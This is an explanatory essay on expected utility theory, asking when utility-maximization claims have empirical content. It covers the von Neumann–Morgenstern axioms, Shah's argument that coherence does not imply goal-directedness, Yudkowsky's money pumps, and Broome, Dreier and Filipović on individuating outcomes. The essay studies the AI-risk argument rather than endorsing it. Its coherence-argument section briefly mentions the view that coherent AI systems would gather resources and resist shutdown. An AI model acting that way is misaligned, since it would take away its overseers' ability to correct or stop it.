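# Restricting the domain of preferences to give utility-maximization claims empirical content

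## Preferences, outcomes and the expected-utility theorem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and philosophy, and artificial intelligence researchers have adopted it too. In the theory, an agent (anything that makes choices) assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, it weights the utilities by how probable the outcomes are under that option and adds them up. It then picks the option with the highest total. People use the theory both to advise on how to choose and to describe how a particular person, firm or machine does choose.

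As a description of behavior, the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility predicts nothing by itself, because some utility function will fit whatever the agent does. It yields predictions when we also specify what the utilities are assigned to and which utility functions are allowed. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have proposed restrictions of this kind, and part of the dispute over whether advanced AI systems would seek power depends on which of them hold.

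### Preferences and lotteries

An outcome is anything an agent's preferences rank, such as a holiday, a sum of money or the state of the universe at a particular time. For any two outcomes, the agent may prefer one to the other or be indifferent between them. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The function's domain is the set of outcomes to which it assigns numbers.

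In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we know only this ranking, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff describe the traveller no better than 0, 1 and 500. Utilities that record only order are not enough for decisions that involve chance. An even gamble between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 has an expected utility of 3, which is higher than the 2.5 for an even gamble between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. But changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second gamble's expected utility to 5, above the first's.

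To pin the numbers down, decision theorists ask about lotteries. A lottery gives each outcome some probability, and its expected utility is the sum

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome oᵢ. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second set of numbers is four times the first plus one, and the two sets describe the same traveller, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same weather.

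### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences between lotteries fit the formula above for some choice of u. There are four conditions, the axioms:

1. Completeness. For any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
2. Transitivity. If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
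3. Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any Z and any p above zero.
4. Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and is indifferent when the two are equal. The function is unique up to scale and zero point, meaning that the functions that represent the same preferences in this way are exactly those of the form a·u + b, with a positive.

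The proof assigns every outcome a utility the same way Bangkok got 3/4. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. For each outcome in between, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst, and p is its utility. By independence, we can then replace each outcome inside a lottery with its matching gamble. This reduces every lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best.

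The utilities are derived from the preferences, so an agent that satisfies the axioms maximizes expected utility whether or not it calculates anything.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the set of outcomes as given. The axioms do not specify whether the traveller's outcome is a city, a city together with the flight there, or the traveller's whole life. Nor do they restrict how one outcome's utility relates to another's. If "Cardiff on a Tuesday" and "Cardiff on a Wednesday" are separate outcomes, one may have the highest utility and the other the lowest. Economists often reach sharper conclusions by adding a condition that is not in the axioms, such as that more money always means more utility.

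Once somebody does fix the outcomes, real choices can break the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and each lottery pays as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
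| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. Tickets 35–100 pay the same within each pair, so their terms cancel. The first preference means that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second means that it is smaller. No utility function over sums of money can satisfy both, so these people violate independence, at least if the outcomes are only sums of money.

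### A short description of many choices

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reads the theorem as a result about compression. We could record how an agent chooses among N outcomes by listing its pick from every pair, which takes N(N−1)/2 entries, or 499,500 for a thousand outcomes. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the thousand outcomes holds the same information. The theorem shows that N numbers are still enough to recover every choice when the options include lotteries, even though there are infinitely many lotteries over just two outcomes. On Shah's reading, a utility function is a compact record of an agent's choices, and we can't infer from its existence alone which outcomes the agent ranks highest.

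The axioms require even less in a world without chance, where the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to. Independence and continuity then have nothing to apply to, so the agent only needs a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) has an example with an apple, a pear and a quince. Suppose an agent strictly prefers one fruit in each of the three pairs. There are eight possible patterns of preference, and six of them are rankings, which transitivity allows. It excludes the other two, which are cycles (apple over pear, pear over quince and quince over apple, or the reverse). Transitivity allows 24 of 64 patterns with four fruits and only 120 of 1,024 with five, so the share it excludes grows quickly as options are added. But it allows every ranking, including those that look perverse to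 us. These counts hold only if the apple offered against the pear is the same outcome as the apple offered against the quince.

### What an outcome can be

For an agent that acts over time, several different things can serve as outcomes. For example, a cleaning robot's camera points at a patch of dirty floor, and a vase stands behind the robot, out of view. At each of two steps, the robot either wipes the floor or waits. In one of the four runs below, a cat knocks the vase over.

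| Run | Actions | Camera images | Vase at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wipe, wait | dirty, clean, clean | whole |
| B | wait, wipe | dirty, dirty, clean | whole |
| C | wipe, wipe | dirty, clean, clean | whole |
| D | wipe, wait | dirty, clean, clean | broken |

A world-state is how things are at one moment. If outcomes are final world-states, runs A, B and C have the same outcome (clean floor, whole vase), ignoring small differences such as battery charge. Run D has a different outcome.

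A history, or trajectory, is the full sequence of events from start to end. Each of the four runs is a different history.

An observation history lists what the agent observes, in order, but not its actions. Under this definition, runs A, C and D are the same outcome because the camera delivered the same three images in each, and only B is different. An action-observation history also includes every action the agent takes. C is now a different outcome from A because the robot wiped twice in C, but A and D are still the same because the robot neither saw nor touched the vase.

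The choice of domain matters because a utility function can give different numbers only to different outcomes. A utility function over final world-states implies that the robot is indifferent between wiping first and wiping second. If the domain is observation histories, the robot cannot care about the vase. If it is full histories, the robot can have any of 24 strict rankings of the four runs, and claiming that it has one of them commits us to very little.

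### Empirical content

The empirical content of a claim is the set of possible behaviours that it rules out. A claim that rules out no behaviour has no empirical content, even if it is true.

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it could face. If each image is either "dirty" or "clean", the robot can face two situations at the first step and eight at the second (two first images, two first actions, two second images). With two actions available in each of these ten situations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. The claim that the robot never wipes a floor that looks clean fixes its action in five of the ten situations, so it rules out 992 policies and leaves 32. The claim that the robot maximizes expected utility over action-observation histories rules out none, because for each policy we can write down a utility function that scores that policy's own actions highest.

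Economists use a closely related notion. *Revealed Preference and Model Theory* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) describes the empirical content of a theory as the set of all its falsifiable predictions. *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) applies this idea to utility maximization. An observer of choices between pairs can catch a violation of transitivity, but no observation can show that a utility function exists in addition to the ranking. "The agent maximizes a utility function" and "the agent chooses by a ranking" therefore have the same empirical content.

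Chambers and colleagues also stress that empirical content depends on what an observer can record. Suppose the records can show that the agent found one option at least as good as another, but never that it did not. Then even a cycle in the records does not refute utility maximization, because an agent indifferent among all the options would produce it.

### The coherence argument about AI

These questions became important for AI largely through an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps from pineapple to onion and from onion to mushroom. The diner now has the original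 slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky argues that other departures from expected utility lead to similar pointless losses, and that a capable agent, or the people and processes that shape it, would tend to notice and remove such waste. An agent that wastes nothing by its own standards should therefore look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. Writers on AI risk have often gone on to infer that such a system would gather resources and resist shutdown. Yudkowsky's most guarded version of the argument, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, concludes only that humans should not expect to predict any particular incoherence in a highly optimized agent. It also allows for unusual designs that escape the argument, and for a better decision theory that nobody has found yet.

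Here, an agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms over some stated domain. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention losing money, so showing that an agent that wastes nothing satisfies the axioms requires separate arguments with their own assumptions. Gustafsson (2022) gives one for each of the four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Yudkowsky says that the pizza example does not show which topping anyone should like.

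The example assumes that the last mushroom slice is the same outcome as the first. A diner who enjoys the round of swaps enough to pay a penny for it has lost nothing. AI Impacts makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

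## How an unrestricted utility function fits any behaviour

Each of the cleaning robot's 1,024 policies maximizes some utility function over action-observation histories, and Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) gives a simple way to construct that function. Shah used this construction to argue that we can't infer that an AI system has goals just because it maximizes expected utility.

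### Building the function from the policy

Take any policy that picks exactly one action a after each history h of observations and actions. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent receives this number at every step, and its utility for a whole run is the sum. Following the policy for ten steps gives a total of 10 whatever the environment does, because the agent always takes the action the policy prescribes. No policy can yield more than 1 per step, so 10 is the maximum. Any policy that might at some point act differently has an expected total below 10.

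For example, suppose the cleaning robot follows a perverse policy of wiping floors that look clean and leaving dirty ones alone. It starts in front of a dirty floor, waits twice and earns 2. A sensible robot would wipe the floor, see that it was clean and then wait, earning 0 because the perverse policy does the opposite in both situations.

We had to know the whole policy before we could write U down, so we can't learn anything new from U about what the robot will do. One reader of Shah's post called it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

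*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) acknowledges that the observation is older than Shah's post, and the philosopher James Dreier had already made a closely related point about preferences. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) used a similar construction to show that some reward function would lead an AI system to behave as its user intends. Let H be the set of histories in which the system does so. If H is not empty, they argue, we can reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, and any optimal policy will then stay within H. They add that a learned model of the reward might not be able to represent such a function, or might need too much data to learn it. The argument doesn't depend on H being good, so H could also be the set of histories in which the robot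 breaks the vase.

### Runs that can end early

The recipe needs a correction if the agent's actions can affect how long a run lasts. Suppose a robot's policy is to press its own off switch at the first step and to wait in every other situation. Pressing the switch earns 1 and ends the run. If the robot wipes the floor first instead, it earns nothing for that step, but it can then earn 9 by waiting for the nine remaining steps, so the policy doesn't maximize U.

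Giving the agent 0 at every step after it first departs from the policy solves this problem. Wiping first now gives a total of 0, while pressing the switch still gives 1. This works in general because an agent that departs receives nothing from then on, while one that follows the policy receives at least 1 more. The history records whether the agent has already departed, so the corrected utility still depends only on h and a.

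Someone who co-wrote the reward-modeling paper pointed this out in a comment on Shah's post. Shah replied that the post had assumed runs that never end. In that case either version works, because an agent can't make up for a lost step by prolonging the run.

### The twitching robot

Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches. It doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal, but the recipe gives it a utility function that it maximizes perfectly.

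Some readers objected that a robot that maximizes twitching could still be dangerous, because it might break down one day and so would have a reason to secure spare parts and power first. That would be true of a robot that valued all twitches equally, since it would skip a few now to have thousands later. But other utility functions fit a robot that always twitches. One commenter proposed making a twitch at step t worth 1/3ᵗ. All later twitches together are then worth half as much as the present one, so the robot never gains by skipping a twitch to protect its future.

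Now suppose a random number generator drives the robot's motors, so the same history can lead to a twitch to the left or to the right. An expected-utility maximizer can choose at random only between actions with equal expected utility, so U has to give 1 to every twitch the generator might produce. If those twitches are the only actions available, U is constant and every policy maximizes it.

We can also choose the function after seeing what happens. Shah says that if the robot breaks down, we can describe it as maximizing a function that gives 1 to breaking at exactly that moment. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends this to every object in the universe, since each one maximizes the function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others.

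According to the same reply, a narrower claim still holds. If it is useful for us to model something as an expected-utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to us. This seems right to me as a claim about useful models, but the theorem isn't enough to apply it. We also have to find out whether the model is useful for the particular agent, and for the randomly twitching robot it isn't.

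### The customer and the waiter

Yudkowsky's pizza example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has the same problem. If the diner cares only about the slice and the money, paying a penny to cycle through the three toppings is a money pump, a series of trades each of which the diner prefers to make, but which together end in a certain loss.

But suppose the customer doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. If each of the three trips is worth two cents to this customer, the round gives them six cents' worth of fun for one cent. The orders and the payment are the same as before, but this customer would have lost out by refusing the first swap.

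Yudkowsky acknowledges that the argument assumes the diner prefers more money, and suggests that the penny can also stand for wasted time. That doesn't settle the matter, because the second customer isn't wasting time either.

We could try to tell the two customers apart by putting all three slices on the table, so that the waiter doesn't have to run. The customer who likes to see the waiter run should then stop paying, while the one with circular tastes should carry on. But if the customer carries on, we can still suppose that they enjoy the swapping itself. A test can therefore rule out a particular account of what the customer wants, but not the claim that they are maximizing some utility function, as long as we may keep adding details to the outcomes.

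### One history cannot contain a cycle

When no chance is involved, only transitivity is left to test. Shah points out that a single observed history can't violate it, because we can rank that history above every other history the agent could have chosen.

If the offers stop as soon as the customer refuses one, there are four ways the evening can go:

| Swaps accepted | Final slice | Paid |
|---|---|---|
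| 0 | mushroom | nothing |
| 1 | pineapple | 1 cent |
| 2 | onion | 1 cent |
| 3 | mushroom | 1 cent |

The customer accepts all three swaps. A utility function that gives 1 to the last row and 0 to the others explains this. The customer's preferences form a cycle only if the first and last rows count as the same outcome.

### What the axioms still rule out

Choices between lotteries with known probabilities can still violate independence, as they did with Allais's tickets. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has a simpler version:

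| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Most people choose A in choice 1 and B in choice 2. Set the utility of getting nothing to 0. Preferring A in choice 1 means that

u($1 million) > 0.9·u($5 million).

Preferring B in choice 2 means that 0.45·u($5 million) > 0.5·u($1 million), or, after doubling both sides,

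0.9·u($5 million) > u($1 million).

No utility function over amounts of money satisfies both. Choice 2 is the same as tossing a coin and making choice 1 only if it lands tails, so independence requires picking the same letter in both choices.

Yudkowsky also shows how someone with these preferences can lose money. A switch is set to A, and someone will toss a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whichever option of choice 1 the switch is set to. Before the toss, the person faces choice 2, so they prefer B and pay a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, they face choice 1, so they prefer A and pay another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved them one penny after heads and two after tails.

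The claim that people maximize utility can have empirical content whether or not these preferences are rational. It is enough that people could make these choices and that no utility function over money fits them. Gustafsson describes the preferences' supposed rationality as part of the main objection to requiring independence in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

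The probabilities have to be the ones the person believes. Someone who thinks option B in choice 2 really pays off half the time can make both choices without violating independence.

The outcomes also have to stay the same across the two choices. Shah's recipe works for someone who picks A and then B, because it can assign utility 1 to choosing A in choice 1 and utility 1 to choosing B in choice 2. Its outcomes include the offer and the action, so getting a million dollars from choice 1 is a different outcome from getting it from choice 2, and their utilities can be unrelated.

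People sometimes defend the usual pair of answers in a similar way, by saying they value the feeling of certainty. Suppose $5 million has utility 10, $1 million has 8, and $1 million plus a minute of feeling certain of it has 9.5. Option A is then better in choice 1 (9.5 against 9), and option B is better in choice 2 (4.5 against 4). Yudkowsky accepts that someone may value the feeling, though he thinks this falls outside the expected-utility formalism. He also doubts that a minute of comfort is a wise reason to give up a good chance of another $4 million.

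### Knowing what the agent would have done

One critic of Shah's post called it misleading to say that all behaviour can be rationalized as maximizing expected utility. We often know more about a system than the one history it went through. For example, we can copy a computer program and see what each copy does in a different situation. The critic argued that Shah's point is much weaker once we know the system's full counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it would do in situations that don't arise.

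Shah agreed that the claim is then no longer vacuous. I think this needs a qualification, because the recipe already starts from a complete policy, which specifies what the agent would do after every possible history. Extra situations help only if the same outcomes come up in several of them. Suppose we offer one copy of a program an apple or a pear, a second copy a pear or a quince, and a third a quince or an apple. If they choose the apple, the pear and the quince, no utility function over fruit fits all three choices. A function over action-observation histories still fits them, because each copy saw a different offer.

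More broadly, the critic argued that we usually have a sensible idea of what the outcomes and resources are. Even a bacterium swimming in search of food has to use limited resources efficiently, and we could check whether it does. Shah also agreed that for a particular system, the extra assumptions are often easy and obvious, and the theorems can then have content. Shah was criticizing the abstract attempt to infer "this system is dangerous" from "this system is intelligent" without any such assumptions.

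### What follows about AI systems

AI Impacts accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour, unless we define "goal-directed" to include all behaviour. Several of Shah's critics accept this too. One of them doubts that Yudkowsky ever meant to claim otherwise, and reads him as saying that expected utility is the right way to model an agent if it has goals.

This point matters for arguments that treat expected-utility maximizers as dangerous in general, because they would imply that the twitching robot is dangerous too. Shah makes a similar reply to the worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. That error could lead to a stubbed toe, but not to a catastrophe. The worry is more serious if the function gets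 some broad concept wrong, such as whether people care about their experiences being real.

Shah's post argues only that we can't infer goals from intelligence alone. This doesn't show that AI systems will lack goals, and Shah treats the claim that humans are particularly likely to build systems with goals as a separate one. An intelligent system could in principle predict the world very accurately and never use its predictions to choose an action. Shah "wholeheartedly" agrees that nobody would build such a system, but this is a fact about the people who build AI, and we can't derive it from the axioms. In a later comment, Shah wrote that we probably will build goal-directed agents. Yudkowsky has since replied that training which grades later outcomes would weed out preferences for going round in circles, which is also an argument about how people train AI.

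## Rules for treating two outcomes as the same

The pizza customer's cycle disappeared once the waiter's trips to the kitchen counted as part of the outcome. Since the early 1990s, philosophers have argued about when it is legitimate to redescribe outcomes this way. They mostly want to know which preferences are rational, rather than how to predict behaviour, but they face the same difficulty that no set of choices violates transitivity if any two outcomes may count as different.

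### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome illustrated the difficulty in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice, who is deciding how to spend a holiday. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because visiting cities bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. He doesn't see choosing Rome over mountaineering as cowardly, because he considers a trip to Rome cultured.

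These preferences form a cycle, yet Maurice has a sensible reason for each of them. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, according to whether staying there makes him a coward:

home, not a coward > Rome > mountaineering > home, a coward.

Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit all three of his preferences.

The same trick works for people with much worse reasons. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb, who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has strong feelings about particular match-ups. For instance, he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb has a ranking too:

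Fiat (against Renault) > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat (against Volkswagen).

Any cycle among three options, not only one involving cars or shares, becomes a ranking if we split one of the options according to what the agent turned down.

### Broome's requirement of indifference

Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them could give a rational person grounds for preferring one. He calls such a difference a justifier. He also gives a version that lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but in which rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a justifier. Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same condition.

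Suppose that having passed up Volkswagen rather than Renault is no reason to like Fiat shares any less. Then Herb's two Fiat outcomes must have equal utility. But his choices require

u(Fiat against Renault) > u(Renault) > u(Volkswagen) > u(Fiat against Volkswagen),

so no utility function fits, and Herb's preferences are intransitive after all. Maurice's are not, provided that staying at home really is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering. Cowardice makes staying at home worse, so it is a justifier.

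Broome used this result against a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, while an extreme Humean does not. Many decision theorists hold the moderate view, because the axioms constrain only combinations of preferences.

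Broome argues that this position is unstable. If Maurice and Herb may both distinguish outcomes however they like, and rank them however they like, transitivity doesn't constrain their choices. For it to constrain Herb's, we have to tell him either that his two Fiat outcomes are the same or that he must be indifferent between them. Either way, we forbid him to prefer a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault to a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen, whatever else he prefers. A Humean can't rule out a single preference like this. Moderate Humeans must therefore accept either that rationality puts no limits on preferences between things people can actually choose between, or that it is irrational to care about certain differences.

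One reply is that decision theory starts only after somebody has described the outcomes, so the rules for describing them belong to another theory. As Filipović points out, that other theory then has to exclude Herb. A theory that allows every distinction that matters to the agent excludes very little, and one that rules out some of them contains the kind of claim about reasons that Broome said we would need.

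It is also hard to say what counts as a justifier. In a variation by Filipović, Maurice isn't worried about being a coward, but he knows that if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to real ones. Broome ties justifiers to the goodness of outcomes, so we need to know whether feeling silly makes the day at home worse in the relevant sense. That is hard to decide without first settling whether Maurice is reasonable to mind. If his feeling does count, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when he could have had a Volkswagen does not.

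Even cowardice depends on context, because people in different places disagree about what is cowardly and how much it matters. Two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, yet Broome's rule might classify only one of them as irrational. A rule based on the philosopher David Lewis's notion of natural properties would be an attempt to distinguish outcomes without mentioning reasons.

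Anyone who wants to use Broome's rule to make predictions needs a list of justifiers before looking at the choices. Otherwise they can add a justifier whenever a cycle turns up, so the rule excludes no pattern of choices.

### Dreier's question to the agent

In 1996, James Dreier tried to save the moderate Humean view by appealing to how the agent distinguishes outcomes. Dreier would ask whether Maurice prefers mountaineering because he cares about how it relates to the particular alternative of staying at home. If Maurice does care, his preferences may be rational. If he simply hadn't noticed the cycle in his preferences, or noticed it but doesn't care about that relation, his preferences are irrational.

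We can state the test more exactly. Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs, and his original choices cover three of them. For his preferences to be transitive, he must also prefer

- home without cowardice to mountaineering,
- Rome to home with cowardice, and
- home without cowardice to home with cowardice.

If he strictly prefers one outcome in each of these pairs, there are eight possible sets of answers. Only this one is transitive, so Dreier's test excludes the other seven.

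However, we can't check most of these answers by making Maurice an offer. Staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is available, so nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying at home without cowardice. Nor can anybody offer him both ways of staying at home at once. Dreier calls preferences of this sort non-practical. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, uses a definition common in economics books, on which preferring A to B means one would choose A given the choice. That definition is hard to apply to a choice nobody could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats a preference as the attitude of finding one option more desirable or choice-worthy than another. Dreier needs something like this second definition. On his account, Maurice can imagine staying at home without the cowardice and judge how much he would like it.

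A choice among all three holidays does test part of Maurice's story. Mountaineering is available, so home is the cowardly kind, and his ranking implies that he will go to Rome. Now imagine a thriftier traveller who makes the same choices as Maurice between any two holidays, but for another reason. He finds Rome extravagant when he could have stayed at home for nothing, and doesn't find it extravagant when the alternative is an equally expensive mountaineering trip. His ranking is

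Rome, not extravagant > mountaineering > home > Rome, extravagant.

If he is offered all three options, he should go mountaineering, because being able to stay at home makes going to Rome extravagant. Each explanation therefore has empirical content once we specify which outcomes it treats as different and why.

But suppose that Maurice, offered all three options, stays at home. This refutes the cowardice explanation but, as with the pizza customer, it doesn't show that his preferences are intransitive, because he may also care whether he had two options or three. To show that they are intransitive, we would have to know that he doesn't care about this difference, which requires evidence about his state of mind.

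Filipović objects that Herb can pass Dreier's test. Herb only has to like "Fiat against Renault" better than Volkswagen, and to have the other non-practical preferences that complete his ranking. That seems quite plausible given his feelings about match-ups, yet his investments still look just as circular. Dreier held that the test still matters in practice, because whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and whether those are rational depends on the agent's other preferences. So the test isn't empty, since someone who chooses in a cycle through inattention fails it. But an observer who has only Herb's trading record can't apply it.

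Many decision theorists similarly let what the agent cares about determine which outcomes count as the same. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, adds that agents can frame a decision wrongly, for example by leaving out a contingency they consider relevant, so there are norms for framing as well as for preferences. He also criticises behaviourism for ignoring how the agent conceives the options. None of these views excludes Herb, because the match-ups are relevant to him.

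### What coarse outcomes leave out

Filipović proposes that an outcome is something a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was available, so outcomes are never distinguished by their alternatives. Some facts about the past can still distinguish them. In an example of Dreier's, $100 that somebody stole differs from $100 that somebody received as a gift, whatever the alternatives are. But Maurice's staying at home now counts as a single outcome, so his preferences form a cycle.

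An observer can apply this rule without judging anyone's reasons, but the rule also counts people with perfectly reasonable concerns as violating expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond gave an early example in 1967, when he objected to using the theory for choices that affect several people. Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equally strong claims to it. The doctor is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, but would rather toss a coin than simply give it to Ann, because the toss gives both a fair chance.

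If the outcomes record only who gets the kidney, both have the same utility, say 1. The coin toss then has an expected utility of

½·1 + ½·1 = 1,

exactly the same as giving the kidney to Ann. Choosing other numbers doesn't help, because a lottery's expected utility can't exceed the utility of its best outcome. The doctor's preference for the toss therefore has no utility function.

A preference for tossing a fair coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets a kidney can be represented by a utility function if "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney without one" are different outcomes. We can assign a utility of 1 to either patient getting it after a toss, 0.9 to either getting it without one, and 0 to wasting it. Broome can allow this distinction because unfairness to Bob is a reason to prefer the toss, though it needn't be an overriding one. *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses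 a case in which the only fair option is to withhold a good from everyone, and notes that a doctor who can't satisfy every claim should certainly satisfy some.

Amartya Sen, also an economist, made a similar point in 1993 with the example of a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket but takes an apple when two are left. If the outcomes are described only as "an apple" and "nothing", the guest strictly prefers nothing in the first case and an apple in the second. Philosophers also use a version that produces a cycle. The guest takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the large one to leave the better apple for the host.

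"Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are easy to tell apart if we know about table manners. Sen concluded that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the guest's aims or the norms the guest follows.

Because an option's value can depend on its alternatives, some philosophers have gone further and concluded that "better than" itself isn't transitive. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, replies that on the most plausible readings such dependence is necessary for intransitivity but not sufficient. The dispute about outcomes extends to attitudes to risk. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, argues that people can rationally maximize risk-weighted expected utility, a rule that lets them give extra weight to bad possibilities. Richard Pettigrew argues that ordinary expected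 utility theory can capture their preferences by redescribing the outcomes, but Buchak disagrees.

Money pumps might seem to be a reason to define outcomes coarsely. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to switch to Rome, then a little more to stay at home. Somebody then offers him the mountaineering trip again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays to go. He has made three payments and ended up with the trip he started with, although his ranking of the four outcomes is transitive.

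Broome replies that the final offer takes something away from Maurice, as if someone had stolen his shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader has no unfair advantage, and that money-pump arguments should protect people from this sort of trade. Filipović (2023) argues in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* that decision theorists who let the agent decide which outcomes count as the same must either accept Broome's conclusion or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms.

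But the trader needs to surprise Maurice. Gustafsson holds that a convincing money pump must work on an agent who knows all the offers in advance. If Maurice knew that mountaineering would be offered again, he would see that he couldn't stay at home without being a coward. He would pay once to go to Rome and make no further trades.

Filipović keeps the coarse outcomes and gives up transitivity as a universal requirement of rationality. Maurice could take the first acceptable holiday anyone offers him, and he would then never cycle among the options. This is a good result for a descriptive claim, because Maurice's choices show that "Maurice maximizes utility over destinations" is false.

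### Counting what each rule excludes

We can compare the rules by adding a fourth holiday, the beach. Maurice thinks the beach is as respectable an alternative to mountaineering as Rome is. An observer records Maurice's choice from every pair, and Maurice is never indifferent. Three options allow eight patterns of choice, as with the apple, pear and quince, and four allow 64. The table shows how many of these patterns fit some utility function under each rule.

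| Rule | Three holidays | Four holidays | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore what Maurice turned down | 6 of 8 | 24 of 64 | Alternatives never change how he values a holiday |
| Broome's rule, with cowardice as the only justifier | 8 of 8 | 36 of 64 | Cowardice is a good reason to distinguish outcomes, and nothing else about the alternatives is |
| Dreier's test, applied to choices alone | 8 of 8 | 64 of 64 | Maurice has preferences between outcomes nobody could offer him |

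There are 36 patterns if Maurice may rank the two ways of staying at home in either order. His choice between Rome and the beach can go two ways. Whichever he chooses, three of the four possible pairs of choices between home and those two places avoid a cycle, and so do three of the four between mountaineering and those two places. His choice between home and mountaineering can go either way, because staying at home is the cowardly kind only in that choice. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36.

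Broome's rule therefore excludes nothing when there are three holidays, but excludes 28 patterns when there are four. For example, Maurice can't prefer home to Rome, Rome to the beach and the beach to home, because cowardice plays no part in any of those choices. Dreier's test could exclude the same cycle, but only if Maurice told us that he doesn't care which of these places he turned down.

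## How economists test utility maximization on choice data

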